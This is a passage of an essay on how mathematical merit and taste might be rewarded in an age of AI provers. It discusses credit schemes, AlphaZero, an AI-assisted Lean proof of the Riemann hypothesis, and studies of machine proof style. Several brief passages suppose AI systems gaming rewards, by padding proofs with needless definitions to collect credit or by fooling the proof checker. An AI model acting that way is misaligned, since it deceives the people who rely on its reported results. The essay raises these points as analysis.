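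Bessis draws his evidence from his own career. He wrote a preprint about Garside categories, structures that generalise an older theory in algebra. He regards one theorem in it as his second-best result, though the proof took only a few pages once the definitions were right. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but he then used one of its definitions to solve a classical conjecture, and that paper, in *Annals of Mathematics*, permanently raised his standing. Bessis calls the version of himself who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the better mathematician he had been when he wrote the definitions.

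The story also partly supports the system he criticises. Other mathematicians have cited the preprint dozens of times, and its language appears in a 700-page book, so the definitions earned some credit. The conjecture provided independent evidence that they were good. If mathematicians had rewarded every definition that its author found natural, they would have had trouble telling his from thousands of useless ones.

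Rewarding solved problems gives proper credit for a definition only when the person who made it also has time to use it. Otherwise, whoever solves the famous problem first gets most of the reward. AI makes this worse, because a system that can solve problems in three hours can get to the solution first after someone else has spent years finding the right framework. A designer could share the reward for each solution among the definitions it relies on, but a system could then add unnecessary definitions to its proofs to collect a larger share.

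### Proposals to change what earns credit

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests that evaluators subtract everything in a paper that standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if the author did it by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive reformulation, a new concept or the organisation of a theory. Guo also argues that mathematics sometimes advances when someone builds a framework in which the original problem no longer arises, and such work would earn little credit in a list of solved problems.

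Guo's rule doesn't require anyone to detect secret use of AI, since the same subtraction applies to everyone. But it makes a proof's merit depend on its date. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) describes how Ronnie Cheng finished a paper in matroid theory and then gave the problem to an AI system called Danus. According to Cheng and his colleagues, Danus produced an equivalent proof without access to his work. Under Guo's rule, the same proof would earn Cheng credit if standard tools were too weak to find it, but none once they could. He would still get credit for choosing the problem, because he had to supply it to Danus.

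A second weakness is that the rule measures what a person contributed, not how good the mathematics is. A very important theorem could have a residual of zero because a machine can prove it. The rule would be even stranger as a reward for AI systems, because a system could score well with work that other systems would not do because it has little value.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to move away from what they call an ownership culture, based on priority and publication records. They propose that hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work. Tao's similar rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it.

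A borrowed proof is much less likely to get a candidate through these tests than through a written application. But the tests take a lot of time, their results are hard to compare between candidates, and they favour fluent, confident people. Hermann Grassmann, whose book most readers could not follow, might not have done well. A committee can allow for this, but then it is using its own judgement and can no longer point to a neutral record.

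Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, doubts that digesting machine-written proofs will ever be prestigious. He expects most of this work to be boring, and he expects companies to offer to automate it too. He cites a case in which Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Tao published a digestion of it, but disclosed that he was reporting AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who may win a game without understanding either.

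The comparison is a good objection to rewarding written summaries, because a person can pass them on without learning anything. It works less well against an oral examination with unexpected questions. Weinreich's own alternative also depends on testing understanding, since he would let anyone who shows that they understand a work as well as its author become its co-owner, even after publication. He admits that explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can take as long as a graduate course, which is too slow to provide the rapid rewards that training needs. He sees the time as a benefit, because he thinks mathematicians value solving problems more than the solutions.

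### Better than a leading mathematician

Chess players can say exactly what it means for a program to be better than the world champion, because the rules define a win and ratings use past results to predict future ones. In the standard Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent of the available points against them. Mathematics has no comparable measure, so the claim that an AI system has overtaken a leading mathematician may mean at least three things.

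The easiest achievement to measure is the number of listed problems solved. If most of OpenAI's 372 main results hold up, its model has almost certainly solved more of them than any living mathematician, and in very little time. Critics should accept that this is a remarkable achievement. But the ranking depends on the list. A mathematician who solves one central problem in geometry could rank first on a short list of geometry problems and very low on a long list dominated by combinatorics.

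It is harder to compare AI with people at posing problems. Erdős was a leading mathematician partly because so many people wanted to answer his questions. After the October release, the economist Joshua Gans, whom thezvi quotes, argued that nobody could yet show that AI made better conjectures than people, though he didn't expect that to last long. In a reasonable test, a system and several leading mathematicians would each propose ten problems in the same subject. Specialists would choose which to work on without knowing who had proposed them, and after five years other specialists would judge what the work had produced. The delay is inconvenient, but asking on the first day which problems look most interesting would mostly test how well they were written.

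The most demanding test of mathematical taste is whether it changes how other mathematicians work. A list of famous problems would credit Deligne for proving the last of the Weil conjectures. Grothendieck would get nothing for that entry, although Deligne's tools rested on his schemes, which a whole subject now uses. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, made a related point in the *Financial Times* after Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI. She called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relied on structures that people had built.

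AI has already changed mathematicians' habits. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A score based on changes in working habits would rate AI as an enormous success, but it would rate email as one too. Grothendieck changed which objects geometers study and which questions they can ask about them. To do the same, an AI system would have to introduce a concept that mathematicians keep using when they work without the system.

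## Rewarding proofs alone and expecting taste to follow

Designers may not need a separate score for worth. If a system can find long proofs only by noticing which ideas matter, then rewarding accepted proofs will also produce taste. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at the Collège de France, defended a similar position in his 2022 Fields Institute talk, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?* He thinks a program that cannot tell interesting statements from boring ones will be extremely limited in what it can prove. He therefore disagrees with people who expect computers to become good at proving statements but to lack any aesthetic sense, so that humans will have to tell them what to prove.

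### From lemmas to theories

The best reason to believe him is that long proofs depend on well-chosen intermediate statements. Suppose a program has ten options at every step and needs a twelve-step proof. It may have to try 10¹² sequences. If it guesses a lemma halfway along, it needs a six-step proof of the lemma and a six-step proof of the theorem from the lemma, which together take at most 2 million sequences. It could test 1,000 candidate lemmas this way and do only 1/500 of the original work. But if it guesses so poorly that it has to test 500,000 candidates, the lemmas save no work. Rewarding accepted proofs therefore also rewards good guesses about lemmas.

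Getting from lemmas to theories takes another step. One way is to average over many goals. If p(g) is how often the goal g comes up in training, we can define

worth(L) = the sum over all goals g of p(g) × (chance of proving g with L − chance of proving g without L).

A definition's worth comes from the lemmas that use it, and a theory's from its definitions. Szemerédi's key lemma would score well under this formula because it has had many later uses. The empty theory built on the squared condition would get no credit, because nobody sets problems that need it.

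The weak point is p(g), because someone has to supply the goals. A prover can judge a lemma by whether it helps prove a given theorem, but a theory may be valuable because of questions that nobody could ask before it existed. Georg Cantor began his theory of infinite sets while working on a problem about trigonometric series, so a given goal can start a theory. But the theory's most famous question was whether any set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Nobody could state that question until Cantor had defined size for infinite sets, so until then it would have had p(g) = 0.

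Schemes are a more favourable case. André Weil had posed his conjectures by 1949, before Grothendieck developed schemes, so a prover working on the conjectures would have had a reason to invent something similar. Even then, the reward for proving the last conjecture would not have come until 1974. If the system sets its own goals, as in self-play, it can also choose p(g), which removes the protection against empty theories.

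Gowers also argues that a statement's interest depends partly on objective features of how it fits into existing mathematics, so computers could learn to recognise interesting statements. This is a weaker claim than that taste follows from learning to prove theorems, because computers might still need separate training in taste.

### What winning taught AlphaZero

Chess provides the best evidence that judgement can come from a reward for results alone. In *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, Wick explains that strong players win by noticing the important pattern and discarding most moves before they calculate anything, not by calculating more than others. He therefore describes positional judgement as a way of pruning the search. AlphaZero learned from the results of games it played against itself, without human games to imitate. It beat Stockfish, a conventional engine, while examining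 roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, so its judgement must have replaced a great deal of calculation.

A prover could learn to rate intermediate statements in the same way, by how often they lead to a finished proof. But AlphaZero was trained to play chess, not to judge whether chess was worth playing or to invent a better game, and building a theory is closer to inventing a game. Wick doesn't claim that taste comes automatically either. He expects language models to produce "plausible, competent, tasteless mathematics all day long", and recommends that students learn to tell tasteful from tasteless work by ranking what the models produce.

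### If automation changes what mathematicians value

The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, whose essay prompted Gowers's talk, started from a thought experiment about a program called Alephzero. It teaches itself school and university mathematics, works through every exercise in a well-known series of graduate textbooks, and is available to all mathematicians the next morning. He asked what would happen over the following decade. According to Gowers, much of the essay is about what makes a statement interesting and how automation might change that.

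If mathematicians' taste changes, a system that learned its taste from old problems could be out of date. For example, mathematicians often treat failed attempts at a problem as a sign of its depth. Once a program can settle most such problems in an afternoon, human failures will be a much weaker sign, and mathematicians may come to value good questions and explanations more.

*Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (Woit, 2022) discusses the essay alongside a warning John von Neumann gave in 1947. Von Neumann thought that a subject far from its empirical sources could follow the line of least resistance and separate "into a multitude of insignificant branches". He thought neighbouring subjects with closer empirical connections, or people with exceptionally good taste, could prevent this. Woit believes von Neumann's warning has come true for string theory. A prover that chooses its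 own statements and earns the same reward for each one it proves has an even stronger incentive to follow the line of least resistance.

In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor was struck by how often a theorem from one field is exactly the tool another field needs. He suspected that this happens because the people who developed the first field had good taste, and asked whether it would continue if computers chose the directions. Eric Lehman replied that it might, since a model that has read far more than any person could be better at anticipating which ideas will be useful elsewhere. Will Sawin expected provers to train mainly on synthetic data, so their taste might depend heavily on how people constructed that data. This is the same problem as with p(g), and larger models do not remove it.

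### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

If Gowers is right, a system that proves a hard enough theorem must have some taste. The Riemann hypothesis looked like an ideal test of this claim. Tao said in a March 2026 interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that mathematicians value the hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

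The Riemann hypothesis says that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a generalised version, made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean.

A system can still game a reward for accepted proofs by fooling the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities tested for this and certified the proof the next day. Mint (2026) reports that two of the checkers they used have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The certificate is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof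 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain the proof.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps of a familiar kind. The estimate bounds sums that measure how far the primes stray from their expected distribution. The bound holds throughout long stretches of the number line, and such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. The first familiar step shows that if the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, the sums would eventually break this bound. The second uses a symmetry of the function to exclude zeros to the left.

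Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that his account reveals a surprising link between the primes and elliptic curves. One central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest case, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 in absolute value must be 0.

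### How much Alpöge steered

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge called proving the Riemann hypothesis his dream after graduating from Harvard in 2014, and describes him as combining his own taste, intuition and expertise with AI. *Quanta Magazine*, as summarised by Torres, contrasts his months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release, where most results came from a single prompt.

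Claude also contributed ideas. The proof uses long chains of theta lifts, a technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. In his announcement, which IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes, Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting how long the chains should be. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and admits to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Without a fuller record of their exchanges, outsiders can't tell how many of the good choices were Claude's.

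An earlier attempt gives a little more evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had found another new result along the way and volunteered to write it up as a paper. Claude had therefore recognised that a by-product was worth reporting, though a person had set the original goal.

The Riemann proof is also a poor test of whether rewarding proofs alone creates taste, because Claude had already learned from a great deal of mathematics written by people, and its sense of which lemmas are promising may come from that. Minimo is a cleaner test because it started from only axioms, and its hardest theorem in group theory was a trivial statement with padding. But Minimo was tiny, so we can't infer much from its failure about what a large system could learn from the same start.

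### New concepts or old tools

Mathematicians care about the proof's ideas at least as much as its conclusion, which most of them already believed. Their first reactions to those ideas differed. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (2026) that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things that people had already toyed with, but at first glance he thought the new proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough in theory-building and how much used existing techniques. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted by *Quanta*, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

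Rubinstein describes an unexpected connection, which supports at least one half of Tao's prediction. The account gives less support to the other half, because elliptic curves and theta functions are old subjects and nobody has yet pointed to a definition in the proof that mathematicians want to adopt. That could change as mathematicians read more of the proof. For now, it is good evidence that Claude and Alpöge could combine known theories in a way nobody else had, but weak evidence that Claude can build a theory.

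### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The released code was far longer than it needed to be, and Alpöge acknowledged that it contained many unnecessary developments. He first said that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he called this a joke on 23 November. Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, meant to be readable (about 300,000 lines) and compact (about 76,000 lines) respectively.

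Deleting unused code would not have achieved this. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how volunteers tried to remove everything the final theorems did not depend on. They could cut only about 8 per cent, and their version never compiled. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the 175,187 files, shows that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other. A score that counted reuse would therefore have rated nearly all of the code as useful, although the compact version has less than 0.5 per cent as many lines.

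Sernau said he had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and then repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation for the new versions, while people provided direction and suggestions. Claude could evidently find a much better proof once somebody asked for one. Lean accepts both versions, so rewarding acceptance alone would have given Claude no reason to look for the shorter one.

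This is a problem for the strongest reading of Gowers's claim. With enough computing power, a system can produce an enormous number of poor intermediate statements and still prove the theorem. Gowers could fairly answer that the system must have chosen the few decisive ideas well. Much of the original code also developed established theories that Lean's library lacked, and the final argument needed only 6.6 per cent of the total.

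By 1 December people had produced several long explanations, but no complete account that mathematicians had reviewed. Rubinstein's 265-page draft still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI and had not had a full independent review. When Sernau's team released the compact code, they warned that no mathematician had read all of it.

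### How machines put proofs together

If proving teaches a system to choose good intermediate results, it should show in the structure of its proofs. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the book three times, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each did so once. The models could cite only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions, and had no access to the human proofs. The researchers compared their citations with those in Thomas Heath's classic English edition, using

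similarity = (number of results both proofs cite) / (number of results either proof cites).

If two proofs each cite five results and share three, their similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. The average similarity was 0.68 between two runs of Opus, but 0.37 between a run of Opus and Heath's edition. About 40 per cent of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 per cent of Heath's. Li and colleagues describe Opus as building from the ground up instead of relying on later, more established results.

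In one example, Heath's proof about proportions cites three earlier propositions, while the model's proof works from the definition of proportion and cites none of them. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions had almost no effect on how closely its citations matched Heath's.

The percentages exaggerate the difference, however. Opus cited established propositions more often than Heath's edition does, about 2,100 times per run (out of about 3,575 citations) compared with about 1,600 (out of 1,889). The bigger difference is in definitions and basic assumptions, which Opus cited about 1,400 times and Heath, who often leaves them unstated, about 250 times. The researchers classified only 27 per cent of Opus's proofs, and 7 per cent of Fable 5.1's, as taking a genuinely different route.

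The models also cited propositions from further back, which is still some evidence of a different style. But Euclid had already chosen all 465 propositions, so the experiment measures how models use somebody else's lemmas and can't show how well they would choose their own.

Aryal's study of 96 OpenAI projects looks at intermediate claims written by a machine. The median project had 1.20 of them per 100 steps of proof, compared with 0.36 in mathlib. The claims made the whole proof longer in 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs and 13 per cent of mathlib's.

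Reviewers polish Mathlib's proofs, which makes it a high standard for comparison, so Aryal added 11 projects from two human research efforts. These projects left about as many claims and assumptions unused as OpenAI's did, so leaving some unused may be typical of research code. The human projects still had only 0.64 claims per 100 steps, about half of OpenAI's rate, but 11 projects are a small sample.

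OpenAI's results suggest that a system can solve hundreds of research problems without learning to choose its small lemmas economically. They don't show that it chose the important lemmas badly, because an average over thousands of mostly minor claims would hardly change if a few were brilliant. The Lean code may also reflect how the system translated its arguments more than how it found them.

### What proofs are for

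De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs like Alpöge's lack what makes proofs valuable. For most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true, and other mathematicians could then use those ideas to extend the subject. Readers also didn't have to take the theorem on anyone's word, because in principle they could check the proof themselves. Ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede admit, but mathematicians can understand them. If they are right, a reward for accepted code leaves out most of the reason for wanting a proof.

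The best reply is that a proof can be certified before it is explained. Once Lean had accepted the argument, Rubinstein and others knew it was worth the effort of understanding, and Sernau's team could use Lean to confirm that each simplification still proved the theorem. Formal checking also reduces the need to take anyone's word. The original code took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but an ordinary computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact version in one or two hours. People who run it still have to trust the checker, and they learn nothing about why the theorem is true. But if someone later explains the same argument clearly, it would be odd to say the theorem had been unproved until then.

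De Toffoli and Duede also expect a proof's ideas to sustain further mathematics, and this may already be happening. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. An independent check confirmed that the new code compiles, but the code assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly. If the extension holds up, the method will have led to new theorems within nine days, before any mathematician published a full explanation of it.
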